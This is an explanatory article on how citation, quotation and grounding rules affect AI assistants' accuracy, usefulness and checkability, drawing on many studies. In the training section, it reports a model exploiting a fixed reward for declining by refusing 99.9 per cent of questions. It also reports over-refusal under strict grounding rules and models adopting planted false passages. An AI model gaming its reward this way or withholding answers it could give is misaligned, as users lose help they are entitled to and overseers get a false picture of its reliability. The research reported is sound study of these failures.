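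The drop for entailed answers was small, but the type of failure changed. Unsupported sentences in quotation answers usually had no citation, which a reader can see immediately. In entailed answers, two thirds of the unsupported sentences had citations that supported only part of what they stated, which a reader can discover only by opening every source.

Paraphrases took over 40 per cent longer to check than quotations even when the information was the same, presumably because a rater had to compare meanings instead of matching words. Having more citations to read also slows a reader down, but it isn't the only cause, because Gemini gave one citation per sentence and its sentences still took longer to check than those in any of the answers built from quotes. Entailed answers are short, but checking a whole one still took about as long as checking a whole quotation answer, or longer.

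### The two film directors

One question asked whether the directors of *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and the 2006 film *Joy Division* come from the same country. The quotation answer consisted of four quotes. They described *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* as an Argentine film directed by Enrique Dawi, Dawi as an Argentine director, *Joy Division* as a British, German and Hungarian film directed by Reg Traviss, and Traviss as a British director. The answer did not include a yes or no.

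The paraphrase was longer and no more helpful. It described Dawi as a contributor to "Argentine cinema" and Traviss as known for his work in the British film industry. A foreigner can work in either industry, so the paraphrase blurred the two facts that the question depended on, which made it faulty by the researchers' definition.

Only the entailed answer began with "No". It then named the Argentine director of one film and the British director of the other in a single sentence. It cited three of the four quotes, omitting the one that gives Dawi's nationality. The conclusion followed from the quotes GPT-4 was working from, but the citations did not fully support it. This mistake is easier to make when a sentence draws on more sources.

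Worledge and colleagues examined 40 quotation answers to questions of this type that had not received the top rating for usefulness, and 21 of them listed the premises without the conclusion. Of 39 quotation answers meant for a third-grader that also missed the top rating, 28 were in an unsuitable style. One about the Episcopal Church, for example, used the word "bicameral". Of 25 such medical answers, 20 were too long. Paraphrasing can fix the style, but it can't shorten an answer or supply a missing conclusion. This explains why paraphrases of the medical and multi-article answers seemed no more useful than the quotations.

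Of the quotation answers that fell short of the top rating, 65 per cent of the paraphrased versions reached it, compared with 90 per cent of the entailed versions. Ratings depend partly on chance, so any second version of a low-rated answer will tend to look better, but that applies equally to both percentages.

An assistant can therefore become much more useful without adding anything its sources don't entail. Most complaints about the quotations concerned their length, style or lack of a conclusion, and a rule that allows entailed answers addresses all three. Raters found Gemini's answers, which had no limit on what they could add, about as useful as the entailed ones.

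Additions help when the sources or the chosen quotes lack needed information. When asked who plays Jack's mother in the comedy *30 Rock*, GPT-4 quoted a sentence about the role that called the actress only "she". The abstractive version named her as Elaine Stritch. The retrieved passages also gave her name, so a better choice of quotes would have supplied it. If the search had found nothing relevant, the name could only have come from the model's own knowledge.

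Drawing conclusions can also introduce reasoning errors. One entailed answer began with "Yes" but then stated that the two places in the question were not in the same country. Current models should make fewer such errors, but even a better model can't quote a conclusion that its source doesn't contain.

The typical error in quoting is taking words out of context. One answer about property rights in India quoted a statement that students were meant to evaluate in a multiple-choice question. Another, about the pop group Destiny's Child, strung together a former member's interview replies without naming her, so it read as though the assistant had been thrown out of the group. But the researchers found that only three of 1,383 citations misrepresented the source in this way.

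### Useful answers and correct answers

The raters judged whether an answer seemed useful, and often didn't know enough to tell whether it was correct. A fluent, concise answer with a false statement could get full marks. Worledge and colleagues worry that people will believe convincing answers that have little support.

The ratings also depended on which other answers raters saw. When the researchers first collected ratings in two batches, the same kind of quotation answer received different average scores in each, so they had to repeat the ratings with all seven systems together.

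More recent evidence also suggests that people's preferences don't closely track an answer's content. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) compares reports from two research systems on 17 topics. Assessors preferred one system's reports on 13 of the topics, although that system covered fewer of the points a good report was supposed to include. Coverage measures completeness rather than truth, but a developer who relied on preference alone would have missed the difference in coverage.

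The prompt for the abstractive answers told GPT-4 to use "accurate outside information" and to revise the answer extensively if it was poor. Their lower coverage under these instructions therefore doesn't show how often a model adds material when asked only to combine sources.

### Choosing quotes before writing

Citation precision was 95 to 100 per cent for the answers built from quotes, including the abstractive ones, and significantly lower for Gemini and for GPT-4 with citations added afterwards. In a sample of these GPT-4 answers, raters marked about a fifth of the citations as irrelevant. Most often the cited passage merely shared keywords with the sentence. For example, a sentence about the purpose of plain English cited a style guide for international technical standards, which also discussed being easy to understand.

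Finding support for a conclusion after drawing it is hard partly because the conclusion may depend on several sources together. Software misses this support if it tests each page separately. Testing combinations takes many more checks, since even ten pages form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. An assistant that starts from the right quotes avoids this search.

In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) built a system in which the model first copies out relevant passages, then groups those that belong in one sentence. Finally, it writes each sentence from its group and cites the passages in that group. They compared this with a method in which an early Gemini model cited whole documents as it wrote.

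| Task | Method | Fully supported sentences (%) | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Cites whole documents while writing | 87.6 | 59 |
| Answering questions | Chooses quotes first | 94.4 | 35 |
| Summarizing several documents | Cites whole documents while writing | 89.3 | 47 |
| Summarizing several documents | Chooses quotes first | 79.9 | 22 |

Choosing quotes first cut checking time by about 40 to 50 per cent, because readers had far less text to search. The method improved support for answers but reduced it for summaries. The test was harder for this method, since a short quote is less likely than a whole document to contain every detail. Of the 109 sentences that failed, about 42 per cent had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence of the source or the next one. Raters found the answers slightly less helpful, at 4.5 out of 5 compared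 with 4.7.

Some evidence favours adding citations after drafting. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared systems that cite while they write with systems that add citations to a draft, mostly using the small model Llama-3.1-8B. On the ALCE benchmark, the most elaborate methods of adding citations afterwards included 75 per cent of the expected citations, against 37 per cent for citing while writing. Across all datasets, human judges found 78 per cent of answers fully supported when citations were added afterwards, and 69 per cent when they were added during writing. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, citing while writing was more accurate but included only 27 per cent of the expected citations.

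Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend adding citations after writing in most high-stakes uses. Their results don't contradict those of Slobodkin and colleagues, because citing while writing is different from choosing quotes before writing. A model that adds a citation at the end of a sentence has already written the claim. Retrieving documents before writing is also different from choosing quotes before writing. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) reports that 58 per cent of methods that use outside evidence retrieve it before writing and 18 per cent afterwards. Many in the first group still have the model select which parts of the documents to use as it writes.

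Starting from quotes also makes it more likely, though not certain, that the cited text produced the sentence.

### When better support is only more copying

A system can become more faithful to its sources by copying more of their words. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) developed a way to separate this effect from real improvement. They trained models to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article. They divided the training examples into four groups by how many of the headline's words came from the article, and trained one model on each group. None of the four models used any other method to improve faithfulness, so comparing them shows how much a system gains from copying alone.

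Three people judged each headline for 200 articles. The last column is the percentage of judgements that called a headline faithful.

| Model | Words copied from the article (%) | Judged faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the least copied headlines | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Second group | 60.6 | 79.5 |
| Third group | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| Trained on the most copied headlines | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| Trained on everything | 76.1 | 83.3 |
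| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 |
| Ladhak and colleagues' selector | 64.6 | 84.2 |

Loss Truncation, an existing method for improving faithfulness, discards the training examples that are hardest for a model to reproduce. It scored almost four points higher than ordinary training, but it also copied more, at 79.6 per cent of words. A straight line between the third and fourth groups gives a score of about 87.8 at that rate of copying. Loss Truncation scored no higher, so copying alone could account for its gain.

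The selector picked the least copied of the four group models' headlines that an automatic checker judged faithful. It scored 84.2 per cent for faithfulness, compared with about 81.7 at the same level of copying on the line between the second and third groups. It copied less than the model trained on everything and was slightly more faithful. When human judgements replaced the checker, the score reached 98 per cent with even less copying. So at least one of the four models had written a faithful headline for nearly every article, and the difficulty was recognizing it.

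These were small models, and the trade-off may be weaker in better ones. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) found it in older summarizers and open models but not in the proprietary models it tested (versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1). But the trade-off hasn't disappeared. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) found that prompting models to reason explicitly often brought summaries closer to the reference versions but could weaken their factual grounding. Models with built-in reasoning tended to produce summaries that were better grounded but less like the references, though more room to reason sometimes made their summaries less consistent with the source.

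Some developers deliberately accept more copying. The summarization method in *BLooP* (2026) gives up some rewording for greater faithfulness. With it, a Llama model reproduced 1.5 per cent of the word pairs in the reference summaries that were absent from the source text, down from 3.5 per cent.

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared prompts that make a model copy from its sources more or less strictly. The strictest prompt lets the model only select source sentences and put them in order. A looser one has the model revise a draft until it copies enough, while a reviewer also checks that it reads well and answers the question. Two automatic checkers rated how well the sources supported DeepSeek-V3's answers. The strict prompt averaged 91.0, the looser prompt 88.9, and an ordinary request for citations 74.6. The looser prompt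 also produced noticeably smoother text than the strict one, according to an automatic measure of fluency. Ladhak and colleagues had found that such checkers give higher scores to summaries that copy more, so the large gap between both prompts and the ordinary request may partly reflect this bias.

Skilled people also don't summarize by copying. In *Not too long do read* (2025), human researchers used more new wording in very short summaries of scientific papers than any of the language models did. If an assistant's citation scores rise after an update, its developer should therefore check whether it now quotes more and concludes less. If so, the scores could improve while the assistant again leaves the film question unanswered.

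### Which kind of answer for which use

Worledge and colleagues recommend different kinds of answer depending on how much harm an error could do and whether the source text already suits the reader.

| Situation | Recommended answer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes, and the sources are readable as they are | Extract or quotation | Finding legal documents for a lawyer; helping a doctor read a patient's history |
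| High stakes, but the material needs rewriting or reasoning | Paraphrase or entailed | Turning a consultation into medical notes; explaining a contract to a layperson |
| Low stakes, and the user wants new ideas or a new style | Abstractive | Slogans, gift ideas, help with grammar |

Most survey respondents who had used both search engines and chatbots preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, and their reasons included wanting to know where the information came from.

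The first recommendation assumes that the professional will do the reasoning. Quotation suits a lawyer who is gathering material for an argument, but a lawyer who asks whether two rulings conflict would get the same unhelpful list of premises as the person who asked about the film directors. That request belongs in the second row, which Worledge and colleagues consider the hardest case because no kind of answer in their experiment was both very useful and easy to check. They expect experts to keep checking these answers.

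A general-purpose assistant receives questions of every type, which suggests that it should choose the kind of answer that suits each question, or let the user choose. It could also mix kinds within one answer, as journalists do, by quoting the most important points and writing the rest more freely. The answer about the film directors could begin with "No" and then quote the two short descriptions, "Argentine film director" and "British film director", each with its source.

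## Whether grounding rules reduce confabulation

Developers usually adopt a grounding rule to stop an assistant from making things up, and it does make this much less common. But it can leave other failures unchanged or even increase them. The examples below again suppose that the newspaper was wrong about the boiler.

| Failure | Example | Effect of a grounding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | Harbour Street opened in 1952. | Much less common |
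| Altered quotation | The council said the pool "shut for urgent roof repairs". | No comparison with and without a rule |
| Unsound inference | Swimmers joined Seaview because the public pools were shut. | Fewer guesses, but models still overstate their sources and reason from false premises |
| Repeated source error | Mill Lane's boiler failed. | More common if the rule tells the model to trust its documents |
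| Omission | The answer leaves out that Harbour Street opened in 1936. | More common when the documents lack the answer |

The best evidence comes from experiments that give one model the same questions with and without a grounding rule. Comparisons between products are weaker evidence. In the newsroom test, NotebookLM made unsupported claims in fewer of its answers than ChatGPT or Gemini did, but the three products differ in many ways besides their rules.

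### Telling a model to stay within its documents

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested a short instruction on 30 cases. Each case gave the model a three-part question and reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. In one case, a user asks whether they must pay the UK's immigration health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. The material confirms the surcharge and gives dependants the same entitlement as the main visa holder, but it doesn't explain what the payment buys. A model may fill that gap by concluding that healthcare is free for the whole family.

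The basic prompt only introduced the text as reference material. The other prompt told the model to answer only from that material and to say when it didn't cover part of the question. Each model answered every case five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged all the answers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, judged them again. The table gives percentages, with Sonnet's figures in brackets.

| | Haiku 4.5, no rule | Haiku 4.5, rule | Llama 3.1 8B, no rule | Llama 3.1 8B, rule |
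|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a claim about a part the material didn't cover | 71 (85) | 0 (2) | 90 (93) | 6 (9) |
| Answered a covered part but added an unsupported claim | 25 (56) | 2 (17) | 26 (41) | 8 (19) |
| Withheld an answer the material contained | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The instruction nearly eliminated claims about the missing parts. These included true statements as well as false ones, because Mohammadi counted any unsupported claim.

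Peters and Chin-Yee, by contrast, found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies led most of them to draw broader conclusions. Mohammadi's instruction was more specific: it named the permitted source and specified what to do when that source didn't contain the answer. This may explain the difference in results, though the two studies also measured different errors.

The errors that remained were mostly exaggerations. One document stated that "most programmes" require an English score of 6.5, and the answer gave 6.5 as the score needed. Another stated that many job sites prohibit bots, and the answer was an unqualified "no". These errors are difficult to count. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts of the answers without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with the weaker judge on 20 and the stronger on 22. The study is also small. One person wrote the cases, and the study tested only two models,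 neither among today's strongest.

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) found a similar effect with three older OpenAI models and 50 questions. The study counted any answer to a question the model should have declined as a hallucination. Instructing the models to decline when the evidence was insufficient cut the hallucination rate from 38 to 0 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, from 30 to 0 for GPT-4o, and from 50 to 6 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

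Ten of the questions came with two sources that contradicted each other, and the model was supposed to decline all ten. Without the instruction, GPT-4o-mini answered every one, which accounts for ten of its 19 hallucinations. It may have repeated one of the two sources each time rather than inventing an answer. A better answer would have reported the disagreement, but the scoring had no category for that.

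### Correct answers lost

In Hintsanen's test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined to answer one of the ten questions whose answers were in the documents. The loss of correct answers is much larger when the documents don't contain the answer but the model could have given it from its training.

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested a grounding rule on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 125 questions about facts in the database Wikidata. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and measured how closely an answer's wording matched the correct answer. With no facts supplied, the models scored 0.299 when told to answer as best they could and 0.035 when told to use only the provided facts. The lower score came from following the instruction correctly. A working assistant would normally have retrieved something, so the comparison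 shows the most the rule can lower scores, not how much it lowers them in ordinary use.

Canedo also tried to measure whether the strict prompt made answers worse when the supplied facts were correct, but could not. Only the strict prompt required a fixed answer layout. Changing how the scoring software read free-form answers reversed the result, so the difference between the prompts' scores partly reflected layout.

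In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) compared models answering with documents only, with documents plus their own knowledge, and with no documents. On medical questions, all three models scored lower with documents only than when they could also use their own knowledge. On questions that needed complex reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.176 with documents only and 0.357 when it could also use its own knowledge, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.089 and 0.161. But the measure gives zero to both a refusal and a wrong answer, even though a doctor would usually prefer the refusal.

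One of their general-knowledge questions asks for the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier whose title indicated that he had been castrated. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "Serb" when it had no documents, but answered "Bosnian" when it could combine the documents with its own knowledge. Under the strict rule it gave no answer, so it avoided the error but also missed the correct answer.

### When the documents do not settle the question

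To apply a rule about missing evidence, a model first has to recognize that evidence is missing. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of documents as sufficient for a question if they contain enough information for a plausible answer. The answer can combine several facts, but it can't assume connections that the documents don't make. For example, documents establish that Bob was born in New York if they state that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born there. Stating only that his mother was born in New York wouldn't be enough.

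By this definition, the two documents about the pools are sufficient for "Did the town have a public pool open in April?" but not for "Why did people join Seaview?". They would still be sufficient for a question about Mill Lane's closure even if the newspaper gave the wrong reason, because the definition doesn't require the documents to be true.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether the documents supplied with a question were sufficient to answer it. Its labels matched human labels on 93 per cent of 115 examples. They then tested several 2024 models in both cases. With insufficient documents, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Giving them documents also made them decline less often overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 per cent of questions without documents and 52 per cent with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100 per cent to 18.6 per cent.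 Some of that fall is desirable, since the documents answered some of the questions, but the models also answered more often when they should have declined.

Blocking every answer based on insufficient documents would be a mistake, however, because the leading models still answered 35 to 62 per cent of such questions correctly. Sometimes they could answer without the documents, and sometimes they guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. In other cases the missing step was small. One question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The documents described that as a video game and stated that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but they left readers to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series, which most would do without noticing.

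Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of how likely it was to be right. A simple statistical model used both to predict the risk of error, and the system declined to answer when that risk exceeded a chosen limit. Among the questions the system answered, the share it got right rose by 2 to 10 per cent. A developer can set a low limit for medical advice and a higher one for a pub quiz, whereas a fixed instruction to stay within the documents can't be adjusted in this way.

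### When the documents are wrong

A grounding rule can't be expected to correct errors in the sources, and a strongly worded one makes those errors more likely to reach the user. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen systems on questions that each could answer without documents. They supplied a passage in which they had replaced the correct answer with a false one of the same type, such as *Uncharted* for *Tomb Raider*. A strict prompt told the system to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. A loose prompt let it rely on its own knowledge when that conflicted with the documents.

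These are average results on one set of trivia questions. Accuracy covers all the questions, with unaltered passages. The last two columns cover only the questions the system had answered correctly by itself.

| Systems | Accuracy, strict (%) | Accuracy, loose (%) | Adopted the false answer, strict (%) | Adopted the false answer, loose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models used through an API, including GPT-5.6 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 21.9 | 9.8 |
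| Four small open models | 79.0 | 78.5 | 37.0 | 24.5 |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning | 83.2 | 83.3 | 48.0 | 37.6 |

Across three sets of questions, the strict prompt raised the rate at which systems adopted the false answer by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on average. It made almost no difference to accuracy when the passages were correct, which partly fills the gap in Canedo's study by suggesting that the strict rule does little harm on short factual questions if the documents are right. It also had no clear benefit. In a separate test of two small models, Zhou and colleagues could not establish that the strict prompt helped a model get the right answer from an accurate document after answering wrongly without one.

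Many grounding prompts are milder and don't tell a model to follow documents that look mistaken, so their effect may be smaller. But models often defer to documents even without such a rule. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that had been right kept their answer only about 31 per cent of the time when a document asserted a wrong one, and about 41 per cent of the time when a user did.

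Permitting models to decline doesn't solve the problem either. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three small models to use only the supplied passages and to decline if the passages lacked enough information. When the answer was missing, the models answered no more than 3 per cent of the questions. When one passage contained a planted error, they answered 41.6 per cent, and 63 per cent of those answers repeated the error while only 3 per cent were correct. The models had roughly followed the prompt, since a passage with a false answer does contain enough information to answer.

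Setiawan then compared each answer with the model's answer without documents, and had the system decline to answer when the two conflicted. This cut the rate from 41.6 to 13.3 per cent, but it also discarded many correct answers, because retrieved documents are often most useful when they correct the model.

Methods that enforce grounding inside the model have the same weakness. Context-aware decoding, one of the methods Huang reviews, runs the model with and without the passage and favours the words that the passage makes more likely. If the passage contains a wrong date, the method may boost that date more than any other word.

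False premises can also come from the user. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026), a model asked how many settlements the Normans controlled replies correctly that the passage doesn't give the number. When told that they controlled 12 settlements of 400 people each and asked for the total population, it answers 4,800. The passage still doesn't support the figure of 12, but the model can now use it in a calculation. Four models tested on school mathematics problems flagged unsupported premises 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the premises were usable in this way. One change to the prompt, intended to help, lowered accuracy by 22 points and didn't improve detection.

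That matters for unsound inferences, because a user can easily put a guess into a question, such as "Since people joined Seaview because the pools were shut, how many will leave when they reopen?" Mohammadi's instruction did stop most simpler guesses. In the health surcharge cases, it cut claims about the uncovered parts from 78 to 0 per cent for Haiku and from 93 to 16 per cent for Llama. Some of those claims may have come from memory rather than bad inference. The cases also didn't test whether the models would still draw a *sound* conclusion from two pieces of material under the rule. Mohammadi lists such questions as a needed next step.

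### Training a model to quote and cite

A developer can also train a model to ground its answers, so that it needs less instruction. DeepMind's GopherCite, from 2022, was an early attempt. It searched the web and backed its answers with quotations from pages it found. People compared pairs of its answers, and DeepMind used their preferences to train it further. The software allowed only word-for-word quotations. Its developers warned that a claim with a supporting quotation can still be false.

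More recent projects use software to reward citations during training. Khan and Bhuyan found that rewarding only correct answers had no detectable effect on how easily planted words could attract a citation, which is a reason to reward the citations themselves. Whether rewarding citations helps depends on the system.

*MCite-RL* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions from images and marks the region that supports each answer. Training it without any rewards for these visual citations lowered their precision from 36.05 to 20.56 per cent, and answer accuracy from 60.0 to 54.2 per cent. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward that judged the final citations, the model learned to mark very large regions, which were more likely to include the evidence, and precision fell to 13.15 per cent.

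The citation reward made no such difference in *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trained a deep research agent. Its developers continued training two copies of the partly trained agent, one with the reward and one without. The copy without it scored slightly higher on average, 61.2 against 60.6. Both copies had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, though, and may have kept what they learned. Most of the agent's improvement seems to have come from another reward, based on detailed marking criteria for each question.

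The two results show that a citation reward can improve citations and sometimes answers, which is useful, but neither directly measures how often the models invented something.

### Training a model to decline

If training rewards a correct answer with 1 point and gives nothing for either a wrong answer or a refusal, a model has no reason to decline. Guessing costs nothing and is occasionally right. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, added a reward *r* for declining:

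reward = 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong, and *r* if the model declines.

If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its average reward for answering is *p*, so it should answer only when *p* is greater than *r*, the reward for declining. A model can exploit a fixed *r*, because declining is much easier than carrying out several searches, and a model that starts with little skill at searching gets more reward by declining. With an *r* of only 0.05, a model trained from scratch ended up declining 99.9 per cent of questions. It made almost no false statements, so it would score very well on any measure that counted only those.

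Zhang and colleagues' solution was to base *r* on how often an earlier version of the model had answered each question correctly. Before some further adjustment during training, they set

*r* = 1 − *p*^γ,

where γ controls how strongly the model is encouraged to try. With γ at 0.2, declining a question that the earlier model got right half the time earns about 0.13. Declining one that it got right 5 per cent of the time earns about 0.45. They also lowered *r* when the model began declining more than expected.

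They compared the methods on a model that had first learned to search from a stronger model's examples. These results are for every 1,000 questions, averaged over three tests:

| Reward for declining | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 436 | 12 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 488 | 273 | 239 |
| Adjusted to the question | 529 | 279 | 192 |

The adjusted reward removed 157 wrong answers but also 23 correct ones. The fixed reward removed slightly more wrong answers but lost 64 correct ones. This is one of the clearest demonstrations that training can reduce false answers without making a model useless. The experiment used a small model (7 billion parameters) and questions with short answers. Another model judged the quality of citations during training, but the results in the table measure only whether answers were correct, not whether the agent's sources supported them.

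Simpler training has worked less well. Joren and colleagues replaced some of the answers in their training examples with "I don't know". The resulting models often gave more correct answers, but still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. *GRACE* (2026) rewards a model for finding the right evidence, answering correctly and declining when the evidence is insufficient. According to its developers, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 annotated examples learned both to answer correctly and to decline when it should, and did both better than earlier methods.

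### A literature review under strict rules

Most of these experiments use short questions with known answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested strict grounding rules on a much harder task, reviewing the literature on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Schultz, a meteorologist at the University of Manchester, had led a published review of the 102 articles that use the term, of which 18 discuss the plume substantially and 84 mention it in passing. The researchers therefore knew the whole literature and could notice errors that most readers would miss.

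The researchers gave all 102 articles to three tools: NotebookLM, Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) and Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5). The first task was to build a database with one row per article, including a supporting quotation and its page number. They then used software to check every quotation against the articles.

| | Codex | Claude Code | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations that were word for word | 100 of 100 | 101 of 101 | 94 of 101 |
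| Accurate quotations on the stated page | 100 | 98 | 42 |
| Passing mentions classed as substantial | 66 of 84 | 34 of 84 | 65 of 84 |
| Articles wrongly marked as describing a prefrontal trough | 0 | 10 | 33 |

The seven faulty quotations came from the right articles, but NotebookLM had dropped or changed words without marking the change. The errors in the bottom two rows are more worrying because checking the quotations would not have caught them. Codex quoted perfectly but treated most passing mentions of the plume as real discussions of it. NotebookLM reported that 33 articles described a prefrontal trough, a separate weather feature, but according to the researchers' own database they did not.

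The second task was a critical synthesis on ten themes, with much stricter rules. The tools had to give a source and page for every claim, use no outside knowledge, and write "Not established by the provided sources" where evidence was lacking. They could not present a repeated but unsupported claim as fact, or claim a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one. They also had to label each statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation, or a "cross-article synthesis inference".

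Two experts rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Reviewer A was Schultz, and Reviewer B was a specialist in severe storms who had not worked on the earlier review.

| Tool | Veracity, A | Veracity, B | Insight, A | Insight, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

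The syntheses were mostly accurate, but the tools broke some of the rules. When asked where the literature agreed, NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus", which both the evidence and the prompt ruled out. The request for areas of agreement may have led to this claim, much as an empty table cell can lead a model to fill it. All three tools sounded more confident on this theme than the articles justified.

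NotebookLM also used two direct quotations in its synthesis and cited both incorrectly. One had the wrong page number. The other is not in the cited article, but matches a referee's comment on the manuscript word for word. If that comment wasn't in the file NotebookLM received, it also broke the rule against outside knowledge. Codex used no quotations. Claude quoted extensively, and every quotation Schultz checked was accurate, though he checked only two of its ten themes.

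One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do. In the original 1968 definition, the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. The tool could therefore have cited sources accurately for its error. The rule against turning repeated claims into facts should have helped, but to apply it the tool would have had to detect that the later articles had misused the term.

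Al Kalbani and colleagues think their prompt partly explains the lack of insight. Every rule penalized unsupported statements and none rewarded justified interpretation, so the tools' answers were cautious. Only one of the three labels allowed reasoning across articles, and the prompt didn't define it. Codex and Claude Code each wrote a definition, NotebookLM had no definition, and both reviewers found the labels unclear.

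This explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because no tool wrote a synthesis without the rules. The lack of insight is uncertain too, because the reviewers disagreed. On a five-point scale, Reviewer A rated the insight in Claude's synthesis 4.2 and Reviewer B rated it 2.5. Across all their ratings, the two gave the same score only 24 per cent of the time. Each tool also did each task only once, on one body of literature.

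Some evidence suggests that the rules left room for interpretation. On the last theme, what research was still needed, NotebookLM only repeated gaps that the articles had named, but Codex and Claude inferred others by comparing the articles. Several of these were close to the recommendations in Schultz's review. For example, both tools proposed tracing where the air comes from across many events. That review may have been in the models' training data, so this isn't proof of original reasoning. To find out what the rules prevented, and whether they improved accuracy at all, someone would have to give the same tools the same articles without the rules.

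## Marking inferences instead of withholding them

In the literature review on the Spanish plume, the tools were allowed to draw conclusions across articles if they labelled them, but both reviewers found the labels unclear. An assistant using this approach answers the question, tells the user that the conclusion is its own, and shows the premises. Swanson published his idea about fish oil in much the same way. Marking keeps useful conclusions that a ban would remove, but it leaves some of the checking to users, so it depends on the assistant labelling accurately and on users noticing the labels.

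### One question, three answers

Suppose the user with the two documents about the pools asks why Seaview's membership doubled in April. An assistant under a strict grounding rule would withhold the conclusion:

> Neither document gives a reason. According to the council report, Harbour Street was closed from 3 March to 20 May. According to the newspaper, Mill Lane was shut throughout April, and Seaview's membership doubled that month.

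An assistant that marks its inferences might write:

> The reason is probably that the public pools were shut, but that is my inference, since neither document gives a reason. The council report shows that Harbour Street was closed all month, and the newspaper reports that Mill Lane was too. I am assuming that nothing else attracted people, such as a cut in Seaview's fees. The club could tell you.

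A third assistant might simply assert the conclusion, with links to both documents:

> Membership doubled because both of the town's public pools were shut.

| What the reader can check | Withheld | Marked | Asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closures and the doubling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who drew the conclusion | There is none | The assistant | Seems to be one of the sources |
| What the conclusion assumes | There is none | That nothing else attracted people | Not shown |
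| How to test it | Not shown | Ask the club | Not shown |

A reader who opens both links in the asserted version will find every fact but no statement that one caused the other, and must read both documents in full to be sure the statement isn't there. The marked version tells the reader that the causal claim is an inference. Someone who remembers that Seaview halved its fee in April can then reject the claim without opening either document.

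Even if the assistant withholds its inference, many readers will infer a cause from seeing the closures next to the doubling. The version that marks the inference also gives them a rival explanation, so it may leave them with a more accurate belief than the version that concludes nothing.

### How intelligence analysts mark their judgments

US intelligence analysts have worked under common written standards since 2007. Congress demanded them after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a mistaken 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a later version of the directive, lists nine standards for analysis. Under the third, a good report "properly distinguishes between underlying intelligence information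 and analysts' assumptions and judgments".

The directive defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgments as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption when it is "the linchpin of an argument" or bridges an important gap in the information. They should also explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, what new evidence would change the judgment. In the pools example, the closures and the doubling are information, the absence of any other attraction is an assumption, and the explanation for the doubling is a judgment that news of a fee cut would change.

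ODNI's standard for intelligence analysts rejects the caution that Wikipedia requires. It tells analysts to present every judgment their readers would find useful, and not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". A president deciding how to respond to troop movements can't wait for a historian to publish an interpretation, and many users of assistants also have no one else who will answer their question in time. But analysts are trained, and their colleagues or supervisor may catch a bad judgment before the president reads it, while an assistant's answer usually goes straight to the user.

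The directive also defines words for probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" means 80 to 95, and "unlikely" means 20 to 45. On this scale, a conclusion that needs four independent premises, each 95 per cent probable, is very likely, but one that needs twenty such premises is unlikely. An assistant that used these words consistently would tell readers how probable it considers its conclusions, which citations alone do not show.

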